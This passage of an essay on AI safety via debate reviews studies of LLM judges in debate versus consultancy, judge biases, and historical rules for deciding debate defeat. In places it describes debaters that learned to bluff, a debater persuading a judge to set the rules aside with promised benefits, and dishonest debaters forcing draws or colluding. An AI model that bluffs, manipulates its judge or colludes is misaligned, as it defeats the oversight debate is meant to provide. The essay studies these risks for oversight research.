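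The gpt-oss judge did worse with an equally specific objection. The critic correctly said that a program gave the wrong output for an input of 0. The judge wrongly stated in a table that the program had a special rule for 0, and accepted the program with 99% confidence.

A critic can therefore name the decisive test and still lose if the judge doesn't carry it out. But the figures for checking are rough, because another language model rated the transcripts and no person verified its ratings. There were also only five pairs, and the three that improved were the most capable, so general ability may explain part of the pattern.

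The benefit of debate also depends on how weak the judge is. When the researchers replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with Qwen3.5-122B, the score after consultancy rose from 0.69 to 0.81, while the score after debate stayed at about 0.84. Debate's advantage shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3.

### What happened without the failing-input rule

Besides the demand for a failing input, the programming judges had three special instructions: work through an example, treat the proposer's defence as biased, and lean towards "correct" when in doubt. Together, the demand for a failing input and the advice about doubt place the burden of proof on whoever says the program is wrong.

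The judges worked out the results by reading the code instead of running the programs, and sometimes they invented a failure. This rule looks like a good neutral one because anyone can run the program on the proposed input and see what happens.

Elasky and colleagues noticed this in cases where the proposer and the critic both said a program was correct, and the judge overruled them. In one, the judge claimed the program would damage a list by writing to position −1, but the line before the write skipped it in that situation. The judge then gave two different accounts of what the program would print for the same example, both wrong.

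The researchers removed all four instructions and repeated the judging.

| Judge | Protocol | Macro-F1 with the four instructions | Macro-F1 without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | Consultancy | 0.692 | 0.774 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Debate | 0.833 | 0.847 |
| gpt-oss-20B | Consultancy | 0.777 | 0.753 |
| gpt-oss-20B | Debate | 0.787 | 0.732 |

The Qwen judge did better without the instructions, mainly in consultancy, where it had no critic. Removing them therefore cut the advantage of debate by about half, from 14.0 points to 7.3. The gpt-oss judge did worse without the instructions, partly because it more often gave its verdict in a format that the software couldn't read.

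This is the closest any of the four studies comes to testing a rule of defeat. It can't show what the failing-input rule does by itself, because the researchers removed four instructions at once and some of them have opposite effects. Distrusting the proposer makes rejection more likely, while leaning towards "correct" makes it less likely. A clean test would remove only the failing-input rule and run the program on each input that the judge or critic named.

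Even running the program settles the dispute only if the task is clear. In earlier experiments with BigCodeBench, another set of programming tasks, judges who saw a debate endorsed 90% of the solutions that failed the tests, compared with 30% when they saw only the solution. The researchers traced the increase to unclear task descriptions and faulty tests. An automated check of all 1,140 tasks flagged problems in 646.

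One description asked for a series whose length was the number of days in a date range, counting both the first and last day. For 1 to 10 January that is ten, but the test required nine. Both debaters wrote programs that gave ten, and the judge accepted them even though they failed the test. A rule that a debater loses when its program fails the test would have penalized both for following the description.

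### Letting the consultants settle the dispute

Jiang and colleagues compared cooperation with debate on 620 expert-level questions to which two consultant models had independently given different answers, one of them correct. The consultants were GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 on some questions, and GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking on the rest. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B.

In debate, each consultant defended its original answer for five turns. In the cooperative version, called disagreement resolution, a consultant could keep its answer or adopt the other's on each turn. The discussion stopped when they agreed or after five turns.

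| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge answers alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Both consultants argue separately, without replying to each other | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
| Answer of the better consultant | 64.6% |

Disagreement resolution beat debate in ten of the twelve combinations of consultants, judge and question set, and the difference was statistically clear in eight of them. It still beat debate in eleven of twelve when the researchers selected questions so that each consultant was right about half the time. But all the consultants were trying to be honest, and the researchers say both methods are similarly vulnerable to a consultant that isn't.

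The judge also had little influence on the result. The consultants reached agreement in at least 96% of cases. GPT-4o-mini was told to check whether their shared answer was sound and was allowed to override it, but it accepted that answer in 605 of 607 cases. If the consultants agreed on a mistake, the judge nearly always repeated it. Someone who knew which consultant was better could have followed that one and been right slightly more often.

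In one debate in the study, the judge held an unproven claim against a debater without a formal rule to do so. The debate was about the key intermediate step in making 24 from 3, 3, 7 and 7, using each number once. Claude argued for 3/7 and gave the full solution, (3 + 3/7) × 7. GPT-4o argued for 6 but never showed how to get from 6 to 24 with all four numbers. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, had answered 6 when it worked alone, but after the debate it chose 3/7 because the case for 6 lacked a complete solution.

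### The theorem on weak judges

Jiang and colleagues also prove that disagreement resolution beats debate when the judge is weak enough. The proof makes four main assumptions:

- As the judge's ability falls to zero, its chance of choosing the right side of a disagreement falls to 1/2.
- If the consultants agree, the judge almost always accepts their answer.
- If they disagree, the judge almost always picks one of their two answers.
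- The consultants are well calibrated, meaning that their stated confidence matches how often they are right.

In debate, the consultants never agree, so a very weak judge is right about half the time. The proof then has to show that cooperating consultants usually agree on the right answer.

Let p be the probability that a consultant gives to the right answer, and let Z be 1 if it chooses that answer and 0 if it doesn't. The calibration score β is the average of (Z − p)², so lower is better. A consultant that always chooses the answer it thinks more likely goes wrong only when p is 1/2 or less. The squared error is then at least 1/4, which means that a consultant can be wrong at most 4β of the time. The chance that at least one of the two is wrong is at most 8β. The judge's accuracy is therefore at least

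(1 − ε)(1 − 8β),

where ε is the small chance that the judge rejects an agreed answer. If we ignore ε, this guarantees more than half the verdicts only when β is below 1/16, or 0.0625.

The experiment can't show that the models meet this condition. The researchers converted "high" confidence to a probability of 0.75, so even a consultant that was always right and always highly confident would score (1 − 0.75)² = 0.0625. Consultants actually scored between 0.07 and 0.14 when they kept or adopted the right answer, and between 0.41 and 0.55 when they kept or adopted the wrong one. At these scores, the theorem doesn't guarantee that cooperation beats a coin toss.

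The first assumption is also doubtful. In seven of the twelve combinations, judges were right in fewer than half of the debates, and in two of those they were right in only about a third. Some weak judges apparently lean towards the wrong side instead of guessing, perhaps because the wrong answer is easier to argue for. Debate can then do even worse than it would under the theorem's assumptions.

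The theorem is a sensible account of when a judge should defer. If two advisers are nearly always right once they have talked, a judge who can't follow the subject should accept what they agree on. The theorem doesn't help the judge find out whether the advisers are that reliable.

With GPT-4o and Claude as consultants, disagreement resolution beat debate by an average of 6.3 points for the weakest judges but trailed it by 3.7 and 2.8 points for the two stronger groups. Judges who could follow the arguments apparently learned something from hearing both sides defended.

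### Judges with opinions of their own

Rahman and colleagues recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge specific factual claims, such as whether homemade cloth masks block fewer airborne particles than surgical ones. GPT-4o played every debater and consultant and could cite reference sources. The judges could ask questions during three rounds, and a session took about 11 minutes. The study ran 448 debate sessions and 448 consultancy sessions.

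| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream views | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |

The study reports that debate's advantage over consultancy was larger for mainstream judges (15.2 points) than for sceptics (4.7 points). The advantages differed because consultancy made mainstream judges worse and sceptics better. In this study, debate itself improved both groups by about 7 points.

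The consultant argued for the right answer about half the time. Judges who started with the right answer and heard a consultant argue against it kept it only 49.3% of the time. Judges who started with the wrong answer and heard a consultant argue for the right one switched 74.7% of the time. Mainstream judges gave up a correct answer in 8.6% of sessions when an opponent was present, compared with 22.9% when the consultant argued alone.

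Rahman and colleagues also had language models imitate people with particular backgrounds and beliefs. These judges were right 78.5% of the time after a debate, compared with 69.8% for models without an assigned character.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* tests prior beliefs more directly. Its 100 pairs of statements concern ten subjects, and about half the judges began with a false general belief about their subject. For example, a judge might think that supersonic passenger aircraft never existed, and then have to decide whether a 1970s US policy restricted an existing market or only funded early research. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued fixed sides in three turns of up to 100 words.

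People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate, a statistically significant gain, and fell slightly after consultancy, from 51.3% to 48.8%. Still, 57.6% is consistent with 53 right verdicts from 92 people, which is hard to tell apart from guessing. Combining several people's votes, weighted by their confidence, gave the best result, a rise from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussion among the judges after the debate added nothing.

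The results for models varied widely.

| Judge without an assigned belief | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma-3-4B were statistically significant. Most of the models had probably already learned the facts, so debate could add little, and a skilled advocate for the wrong side could talk them out of correct answers.

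The researchers also assigned beliefs to model judges, telling them to "respond authentically from this perspective" but allowing them to change their minds for "sufficiently strong reasons". When the assigned belief was false, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1% after debate, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. A judge that kept the wrong answer may have been hard to persuade, or it may have been following the instruction to respond from its assigned perspective. The researchers acknowledge that they can't tell which.

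Groups of model judges were also biased towards the majority. Three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a joint verdict, with two of them assigned the true belief. Their accuracy fell from 92.6% to 81.9% when they deliberated. The accuracy of seven-judge panels drawn from different models rose from 58.3% to 64.3%, but the judges also had varied personal backgrounds, so the mix of models may not explain the gain.

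### Speaking order, length and confidence

Model judges tend to favour whoever speaks second when debaters take turns, according to *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, which used subjective questions. Later studies have mostly worked around this bias. Elasky and colleagues had both debaters speak at once, while Jiang and colleagues ran each debate in both orders and averaged the results. These precautions protect the studies' measurements from the bias, but a judge that sees a debate in only one order may still be biased.

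Extra speeches from one side make a judge more likely to agree with that side, whether or not it is right. In the puzzle experiments by Elasky and colleagues, the Opus judge saw either a solution alone or a solution followed by the proposer's arguments for it. Adding the arguments reduced rejections of right solutions from 21.0% to 2.5% of all cases, but increased acceptances of wrong solutions from 16.0% to 27.7%.

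The benefit of debate seems to come from one independent criticism rather than from the amount of argument. In the three pairs that benefited from debate, verdicts based on the critic's opening alone matched those after the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases. Adding a second consultant that argued for its own answer didn't help, and it made the smallest Qwen judge worse.

That result applies to judging finished models. In the August 2026 training study, rebuttals did help a weakened judge, because the critic had learned to bluff. Models not trained to win debates have had less chance to learn such tactics.

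Debaters also misjudge their own prospects. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, by Prasad and Nguyen (2025), reports that models on opposite sides of a debate often both expect to win. Under Barnes and Christiano's rule, a debater must give up part of its score to pursue a claim. If both debaters are overconfident, both will keep giving up points, and the debate will continue long after a debater that judged its chances accurately would have stopped.

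Judges' confidence is also an imprecise guide. Vanessa Kosoy's proposal to reward debaters according to the judge's stated probabilities works best if those probabilities are informative. Rahman and colleagues found that the average squared gap between people's stated confidence and the outcome was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Always answering 50% would score 0.25, so even after a debate, people's probabilities were only slightly more informative than that.

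High confidence was more useful for picking out reliable verdicts. In the study of scientific developments, 75% of people who reported confidence of at least 85 out of 100 after a debate were right. But only 27.6% of verdicts met that threshold, so a system that relied on it would leave most questions undecided.

### Persuading a judge to set the rules aside

Joe Collman has argued that even if a judge understood an instruction perfectly, a strong debater could persuade the judge that ignoring the rules would do more good than following them.

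Suppose two AIs debate which of two bridge designs is cheaper. One gives the right answer with a sound argument. The other explains how to prevent a disease outbreak and says that this matters far more than the cost of a bridge. If the explanation is convincing, a judge who cares about consequences may vote for the second debater. That vote rewards changing the subject, and both debaters learn to look for the most beneficial thing they can say instead of answering the question.

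This can happen even when the judge is sensible and the information is true, because the judge has a goal besides giving the correct verdict, and a sufficiently capable debater can appeal to it. A debater could also invent the benefit, and a judge who knows less than the debaters may not be able to tell.

One reply is that the judge can use the information without voting for the debater who gave it, because it is just as useful whichever way the judge votes. After a debater explains how to prevent the outbreak, the judge can pass this on to a doctor and still rule that the other debater answered the question about bridges.

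The reply works less well if the debater makes the benefit depend on the vote. The debater could give half the explanation and promise the rest after a win, or argue that rewarding it now will make future systems more willing to volunteer useful information. The judge would then need a reason stronger than the promised benefit to keep to the rules. One reason is that a judge who accepts such offers will attract more of them, and most will probably be false.

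Collman thinks narrow, local verdicts are less exposed to this kind of persuasion. A judge who only has to say whether 18 and 13 make 32 has much less room to consider what would be good for the world than a judge who has to choose the better of two whole answers. Anyone reviewing the verdict on the sum can also see at once if it is wrong. The debater can still try to persuade the judge to give a wrong verdict on the sum for the greater good, but it can't present this as a reasonable reading of the question.

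None of the four studies tested this danger. Their debaters argued about the question they were given, often under strict word limits, and had never trained against these judges. A test would have to reward debaters for winning by any argument, then count how often the judge knowingly voted against the instructions.

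## Whether a rule of defeat can avoid taking sides

Even if a judge follows the rules exactly, the rules themselves may favour one of the answers. Arguably, rules can avoid this by making a debater lose for contradicting itself or for never supporting a claim it had to support. The judge can detect either failure by comparing the debater's statements with each other, without needing an opinion on the subject of the debate.

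### Judging speakers by their own record

The Australian philosopher Charles Hamblin worked out a version of this idea in *Fallacies* (1970). In his dialogue games, each speaker has a commitment store, a public list of the statements that the speaker has made or accepted. Asserting something adds it to the list, and retracting it takes it off. Anyone who has followed the conversation can check the list, because it doesn't depend on what anybody believes. If a speaker says that every well in a town is clean, and later that one of them contains lead, someone who has never seen the town can tell that the two statements conflict.

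Someone still has to decide whether a speaker who has contradicted themselves may withdraw a claim. In *Commitment in Dialogue* (1995), Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe described permissive dialogues, in which people can usually withdraw what they have conceded, and rigorous ones, in which they can't. The permissive rules would let the speaker drop the first claim and say that the other wells are clean, while the rigorous rules would let the contradiction stand. Both sets of rules treat the two speakers alike, and the judge can apply either without testing the water.

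Medieval universities had an exercise, called *obligationes*, that depended even more on consistency. In the version Walter Burley described in about 1302, an opponent puts forward a statement, usually a false one. A student in Oxford might have to accept "You are in Rome". The student must then grant whatever follows from that statement and the earlier answers, deny whatever conflicts with them, and answer everything else according to the facts. A student who grants inconsistent statements fails.

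The opponent might next propose, "Either you are not in Rome or you are a bishop." This neither follows from the opening statement nor conflicts with it, so the student must answer according to the facts. The student is actually in Oxford, so the statement is true and the student grants it. But "You are a bishop" then follows from what the student has accepted, so the student must grant that too. If the opponent had proposed "You are a bishop" first, the student would have denied it.

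An examiner can mark this exercise without knowing anything about the student's travels or career. For the same reason, a good student can defend a falsehood to the end without failing. The rule tests whether someone can stay consistent, so it helps a judge find the truth only if it is harder to stay consistent when defending a false story than a true one.

Even people who played this game disagreed about what consistency required. In the 1330s, Roger Swyneshed proposed judging what follows and what conflicts by the opening statement alone, not by earlier answers. Under his rule, a student can grant the opening statement "You are in Rome", grant "You are not a bishop", and then deny "You are in Rome and you are not a bishop", because that last statement is in fact false. Burley's examiner would fail the student for these answers.

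### Playing "p or not p" under two rules

A rule about who may speak again can also settle a dispute in logic. In the late 1950s, the German logician Paul Lorenzen began to define logical truth through a game in which a proponent defends a statement against an opponent. A statement is logically true if the proponent can always win. The game needs three rules here:

- If the proponent says "A or B", the opponent may ask which, and the proponent must choose one.
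- If the proponent says "not A", the opponent attacks by asserting A.
- The proponent may assert a simple statement, such as p, only after the opponent has asserted it.

The proponent opens with "p or not p", and the opponent asks which. The proponent can't choose p because the opponent hasn't asserted it, so the proponent chooses "not p". The opponent attacks by asserting p.

If the rules let the proponent answer each question only once, it has no move left and loses. If the rules let the proponent revise its answer, it can now choose p, because the opponent has just asserted p. The opponent has no reply, so the proponent wins.

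The strict version of the game produces intuitionistic logic, in which a player can't assert "p or not p" without a way to establish one of the two. The permissive version produces classical logic, which most mathematicians use. Anyone who picks a rule about revising answers therefore takes a position on which logic is right, even though the rule covers only the order of play.

This affects real arguments. Two debaters might disagree about whether there are irrational numbers x and y for which x to the power y is rational. The one who says yes offers √2 for both. The opponent replies that √2 to the power √2 is irrational. The first debater then offers that number as x and keeps √2 as y, since

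(√2^√2)^√2 = √2² = 2.

The opponent has already said that the new x is irrational, so one pair or the other must work. The first debater wins with a short argument under the permissive rule, but the strict rule requires it to say at the start which pair works, and that takes a much harder theorem.

This debater would also lose under the 2018 rule that a debater who switches arguments loses. The digit experiment suggested that there is good reason for that rule. The debater could avoid losing by announcing in advance that its argument covers two cases. But then the rules would have to specify whether "one of these two pairs, I don't know which" counts as an answer, which the two schools of logic disagree about.

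### A debater who accepts a contradiction

The philosopher and logician Graham Priest holds that some contradictions are true. His best-known example is the sentence "This sentence is not true." If it is true, then what it says is correct, so it isn't true. If it isn't true, then that is just what it says, so it is true. Priest concludes that it is both true and not true.

In a debate about whether Priest is right that some contradictions are true, the debater on his side has to contradict itself just to give its answer. A judge who treats every contradiction as a defeat would end the debate after that debater's opening statement, so the rule would settle the question before the judge heard any arguments.

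A rule that debaters lose if they contradict themselves doesn't take sides on most subjects. Graham Priest, who thinks some contradictions are true, doesn't think that water both spills out of a tub and stays in it. He also rejects the classical principle that a contradiction implies every statement, so accepting one contradiction doesn't commit him to others.

A narrower rule would avoid the problem by declaring a debater defeated only when it both accepts and rejects the same statement. Priest could accept that rule, because he distinguishes rejecting a statement from accepting its negation and thinks that nobody can rationally accept and reject the same statement at once. However, a dishonest debater who contradicted itself about the iceberg could then say that it accepts both statements. To rule against it, the judge would need an opinion on which subjects allow true contradictions. For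 almost every question that people would ask an AI system, the broader rule seems better.

### What counts as proved

A missing proof is harder to judge neutrally than a contradiction, because standards of proof differ even in ordinary subjects. A mathematician, a court and an engineer may disagree about whether the same argument is complete.

In recursive debates, this standard comes from the judge. Christiano told Demski that debates with few steps left "are supposed to ground out with the judge's priors". A debater might end by saying that a floating object displaces its own weight of water. This proves the debater's point to a judge who finds it self-evident, but not to one who has never heard of it. The two judges name different losers, even though both follow the same instruction and neither rules on the original question.

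The result also depends on whether the judge looks for a sound proof or a true answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Śrīharṣa* describes an example from 12th-century India. Someone mistakes mist on a distant hill for smoke and concludes that there is a fire, and there happens to be one. Śrīharṣa, a philosopher and poet, used the case to argue that true awareness isn't enough for knowledge, and that nobody had managed to say what else knowledge requires. A debater who reasoned from the mist in this way would lose under a rule against unproven claims, although its answer is right.

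He was joining a centuries-old dispute among Indian philosophers about what makes someone lose a debate and what debaters must accept before they start.

### Twenty-two grounds for defeat, or two

The *Nyāyasūtra*, the founding text of the Nyāya school, opens with a list of sixteen topics, including debate aimed at truth, debate aimed at victory, purely destructive debate, and "defeat situations". The school distinguished 22 grounds for defeat, such as abandoning one's own thesis.

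The *Nyāyasūtra* also allowed tricks, such as distorting what an opponent meant, in debates aimed at victory. Sasaki (2020), in *Dharmakīrti's Vādanyāya and the History of Conceptions of Debate in Indian Logic*, quotes its justification that hostile debate protects the truth the way thorny branches protect seedlings.

The Buddhist philosopher Dharmakīrti rejected this in the 7th century. He replied that if protecting the truth justified tricks, it would also justify attacking opponents with fingernails and weapons, or setting them on fire. He thought well-educated people should debate for the benefit of others. He also replaced the 22 grounds with two, one for each side. The proponent falls short by saying things that contribute nothing to the proof, and the opponent by failing to point out a defect in it.

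On Sasaki's reading of Dharmakīrti, a debater who falls short doesn't always lose. The proponent wins only by explaining the truth, and the opponent wins only by exposing a real fault and so removing a misunderstanding. If the proponent gives a correct proof but fails to answer a mistaken objection from the opponent, nobody wins, because the proof had no fault to expose and the proponent hasn't corrected the opponent's mistake.

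This prevents a debater from winning with a bad objection that happens to go unanswered, but it requires the judge to know that the objection was bad. To tell real faults from apparent ones, the judge has to understand the argument, and in many debates that means having a view on the disputed claim. Dharmakīrti's rules are therefore much less neutral than the ones he attacked, though they are fairer.

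According to Shah's *Indian Logic Part 03*, the later Nyāya philosopher Jayanta replied that Dharmakīrti's two grounds for defeat, properly understood, only repeated Nyāya's own definition. He added that Nyāya's 22 types of defeat were examples, not a complete list.

That is a reasonable defence of the list, but an open list gives the judge more to decide. The judge can penalise a trick that nobody thought to forbid, though debaters then can't be sure in advance what will make them lose, and the judge's opinion affects the result whenever something unlisted comes up. Anyone who writes instructions for the judge of an AI debate faces the same trade-off.

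### Entering a debate without accepting means of knowledge

Śrīharṣa also had a more fundamental disagreement with Nyāya, about what debaters must accept before they begin. Nyāya philosophers required them to accept that there are means of knowledge, such as perception, inference and testimony. Śrīharṣa wanted to question those means, so this condition would have kept him out of the debate.

Timalsina (2016), in *Śrīharṣa on Knowledge and Justification*, sets out four reasons that Śrīharṣa considered for the condition, along with his answers:

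1. Debating might be inseparable from accepting the means of knowledge. But the Buddhist Nāgārjuna and the materialist Jayarāśi had argued without accepting them. If that wasn't debate, Nyāya philosophers had no reason to try to refute it.
2. The means of knowledge might be the cause of what debaters say. But this argument is circular. It uses the debaters' speech to establish the means of knowledge, and the means of knowledge to establish what the debaters affirm.
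3. Accepting them might be the custom. But a custom can be useful without being true.
4. Without the condition, somebody could win a debate while accepting no means of knowledge, which sounds absurd. Śrīharṣa replied that people who take no position on whether such means exist can still follow the procedure.

He argued that debaters do need to agree on the rules. In a passage that Timalsina quotes in Sanskrit, the winner is the debater whom a neutral arbiter finds to have kept to the rules laid down for the debate, and the loser is the one whom the arbiter does not find to have done so. This rule is neutral because the arbiter considers only conduct and never has to decide whose view of the world is correct.

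Nyāya philosophers had several replies available, some of which predated Śrīharṣa. In the 5th century, Vātsyāyana objected to debaters who attack every thesis and claim to have none themselves. He observed that some of them treat destructive criticism as their thesis, and others make positive claims elsewhere. Nyāya philosophers saw this kind of arguing as grounds for disqualification.

Dasgupta's *History of Indian Philosophy* reports that Udayana, a 10th-century Nyāya philosopher, argued that doubt has to stop where it would contradict our own actions. For example, nobody can believe that fire causes smoke and still doubt it. The same argument would apply to a debater. By offering reasons, the debater acts as if reasons can establish something, so it can't then claim to doubt whether they do.

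Śrīharṣa's own text contains a third reply, from an imagined opponent who says that even starting a debate requires accepting, at least by convention, that the means of knowledge exist. Śrīharṣa grants only the convention. He says a debate requires the thought that something exists, not its actual existence, since people can argue about a rabbit's horns even though rabbits have none.

Jayatīrtha, who belonged to a rival school of Vedānta, later took a line similar to Nyāya's. According to *History of Indian Philosophy*, he held that people who enter a discussion must admit the means of proof, and then whatever those means prove.

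Śrīharṣa seems right about the debaters, since a judge can check whether they keep to the rules without asking what they believe about knowledge. But to find that a debater has broken a rule, the judge must trust their own memory of what the debater said and infer that the rule applies to it. The rule therefore works only if the judge accepts some means of knowledge, and Udayana's argument applies to a judge who reaches verdicts this way.

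Relying on the judge's memory and inference does no harm in a debate about icebergs, because both sides trust them. It matters when the debate is about memory and inference themselves. Surendranath Dasgupta's *A History of Indian Philosophy Volume 2* points out that showing Śrīharṣa's arguments to be faulty only helps him, since he claims that arguments fail by their own standards. A judge applying the usual rule would declare him defeated for a flaw that counts as evidence for his conclusion.

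Śrīharṣa also argued that a debate can show only that nobody has refuted a thesis yet. Even if the two debaters and the arbiter find no contradiction in it, they or somebody else may find one later. Christiano accepted a similar limit for unchallenged statements.

### Are viruses alive?

Few users will ask an AI system about the foundations of logic, but users will often ask questions whose terms have no settled meaning. A reader of OpenAI's 2019 report gave the example of whether viruses are alive.

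One debater says viruses are alive because they have genes, copy themselves and evolve. The other says they aren't, because they have no metabolism of their own and can't reproduce outside a cell. Each accepts all the facts the other relies on. Neither has contradicted itself, and no further experiment would settle the question.

If two AIs debate whether viruses are alive and neither proves its case, a judge who puts the burden of proof on whoever answers "yes" will rule that viruses aren't alive. If the question were whether viruses are lifeless, the same rule would produce the opposite verdict. The wording of the question would decide the outcome, even though the judge applied the rule correctly both times.

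Cross-examination can make matters worse, because whoever offers a definition is soon contradicting it. If the first debater defines living things as those that can reproduce, the second brings up mules, which are alive but almost always sterile. The first can respond to a definition based on active metabolism by bringing up dormant bacterial spores. The safest course is to offer no definition and attack the other side's. Śrīharṣa's main work consists largely of attacks like these on Nyāya definitions, and he noted that his opponents could use the same arguments against each other. Because a rule that punishes only contradiction rewards people for having no position, Vātsyāyana's objection to debaters without a thesis looks more sensible.

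It can also be unclear whether two debaters disagree at all. Scott Garrabrant, an AI alignment theorist, suggested letting them defend unrelated claims and asking which is more likely to be true. Demski thought this exposed difficulties that the usual arrangement hides. Before comparing the arguments, the judge must work out whether the two answers differ and whether they exclude each other. Someone who says "viruses evolve, so they are alive" and someone who says "viruses have no metabolism, so they aren't" may only be using "alive" differently. Rohin Shah replied that answering the same question makes the comparison meaningfully easier, but agreed that it may still be hard.

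The reader who raised the question about viruses observed that biologists mostly dealt with it by understanding the complications and no longer insisting on a category. Questions about values can't always be handled this way. A hospital with one kidney might have to choose between a patient of 30 who would gain 20 years of life and a patient of 60 who would gain eight but has waited much longer. Two debaters can agree on every medical fact and each apply a consistent principle. The hospital still has to choose a patient, even though neither debater can prove whether years gained or years waited matter more.

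### Agreeing on the standard beforehand

The debaters could settle the standard before they start, as Śrīharṣa proposed. In the debate about viruses, they might agree that "alive" means having a metabolism, which would leave only the factual question of whether viruses have one.

The history of Indian debate gives some reason to think that opponents can share rules. *マドヴァ派における議論の勝敗規則*, a study in Japanese of the rules of victory and defeat in one Vedānta school, explains that Nyāya's theory of defeat reached a kind of completion with Udayana, after criticism from the Buddhist Dharmakīrti. Jain and Vedānta philosophers later adopted Udayana's theory and developed it critically, though they disagreed with Nyāya about much else. The Nyāya writer Bhāsarvajña compared Buddhists to wild animals that would eat the sprout of knowledge, but Sasaki thinks it fairly certain that he took from Dharmakīrti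 the idea that debate should benefit others.

However, agreement on a rule doesn't show that the rule is good. Frans van Eemeren's theory of argumentation, which *The Pragma-Dialectics of Dispassionate Discourse* applies to early Nyāya, distinguishes two kinds of validity. Rules have conventional validity if the participants find them acceptable, and problem-validity if they are necessary and sufficient to keep fallacies out. If two debaters agreed that the last speaker wins, their rule would have conventional validity but not problem-validity.

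An agreement can also contain a conflict that nobody notices. Śrīharṣa attacked definitions using three criteria he took to be common ground with Nyāya. A definition must fit all and only the right cases, it must not be circular, and it must name a single property all the cases share. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that avoiding circularity matters if a definition is meant to tell one kind of thing from another, whereas a single shared property matters if it is meant to explain why people use one word for all the cases.

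A definition might count something as alive if it either has a metabolism or evolves inside the cells of things that have one. This may separate the living from the lifeless quite well, but it fails the demand for a single property. Debaters who had agreed that definitions must be adequate would still not have agreed on whether this one is.

In an AI debate, it also matters who agrees to the standard. Two copies of one network may accept the same standard easily because they share the same assumptions, but the people who will live with the verdict had no part in that agreement. If the designers choose the standard instead, they may settle the answer before the debate begins. For example, if they define "alive" as having a metabolism, the side arguing that viruses are alive will lose because viruses have no metabolism.

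### Debating the standard

If fixing the standard in advance gives one side the win, the debaters could argue about the standard too. The debater who says viruses are alive could challenge the definition of life, explain why biologists might prefer another, and let the judge rule on the definition first.

Arguing about terms uses up rounds that the debaters need for the subject itself. If they spend three of ten rounds on what "sum" means, the seven left can only narrow a dispute about 1,024 numbers to a block of eight, which the judge can't add up. A debater who expects to lose on the facts therefore has a reason to argue about terms for as long as the rules allow.

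Deciding the debate about the standard also requires a standard. Nāgārjuna pressed this point against philosophers who relied on means of knowledge. He argued that if those means need other means to establish them, the series never ends, and if they need nothing, then it isn't true that everything needs a means of knowledge to establish it. Some philosophers replied that a means of knowledge establishes itself, as a fire lights up both itself and the things around it. Nāgārjuna answered that a fire is never dark, so it has no need to light itself up, and that a fire that acted on itself should also burn itself.

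An AI debate can't go on forever, so in practice the judge has to end the series of disputes. The judge's priors then settle the last dispute about standards, just as they settle the last dispute about facts. The debaters have at least shown the judge what depends on the choice of standard, which a fixed definition of defeat doesn't do.

Disputes over definitions might be better settled by what the person who asked the question meant. A member of OpenAI's team suggested defining a question by how the asker would have explained it when asking. A nurse who asks whether viruses are alive may want to know whether an antibiotic will work on them, and the debaters can argue about that without defining life. But the asker may never have thought about the point that matters. The team member was unsure whether a question's meaning should include things the asker didn't know when asking it.

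### Allowing a draw

The judge could also decline to name a loser. Dharmakīrti's system allowed this, and it seems the honest result when two debaters agree on the facts about viruses but disagree over a word.

In training, a draw helps whoever would otherwise lose. If a win scores +1, a draw 0 and a defeat −1, a dishonest debater that loses 80% of its debates and wins the rest averages −0.6. If it can turn half of its debates, wins and losses alike, into draws by making the question look hopelessly unclear, its average rises to −0.3. Training would then reward it for confusing the judge, even though it would win less often.

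A penalty for drawing would have to be larger than 0.6 to remove this incentive, and it would also apply to the honest debater. If the penalty were exactly 0.6 and half of the honest debater's debates were drawn, its average reward would fall from +0.6 to zero. The rewards would also no longer be zero-sum, which could give the debaters an incentive to collude.

In his exchange with Demski, Vojtěch Kovařík suggested letting the second debater give the same answer as the first, with a draw as the default result. He thought this might lead to better equilibria but would make a poor training signal.

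Draws also reduce what people can learn from a debate. The reader who asked about viruses noted that if a tie counts as a result, debate may still be able to address very hard questions but return many uninformative ties. After a draw, the hospital would have to decide about the kidney without any help from the debate.

### Staying where people share a standard

The last response is to use debate only where people already agree on what counts as a contradiction or a proof. Arithmetic and much of physics and programming qualify. The judge still relies on priors to decide the final claim in these fields, but nearly everyone shares those priors.

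The boundary of such a field is less clear than it looks. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken's 1976 proof of the four-colour theorem relied on a computer calculation too long for anyone to check by hand, and some mathematicians doubted that it counted as a proof. Programming has disputes too, such as those over the unclear task descriptions in BigCodeBench. Somebody would have to decide which questions fall inside the boundary, and a debater who expected to lose if its question fell inside would argue that it fell outside.

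This response also excludes many of the questions people hoped to use debate for. Whether a new safety scheme is good enough, or whether a policy is fair, depends on standards that people dispute. Debate could still help with parts of these questions. In the kidney case, a judge could rule on how many years each patient would probably gain and how long each has waited. The hospital's staff would then know what they were choosing between, but they would still have to make the choice themselves.
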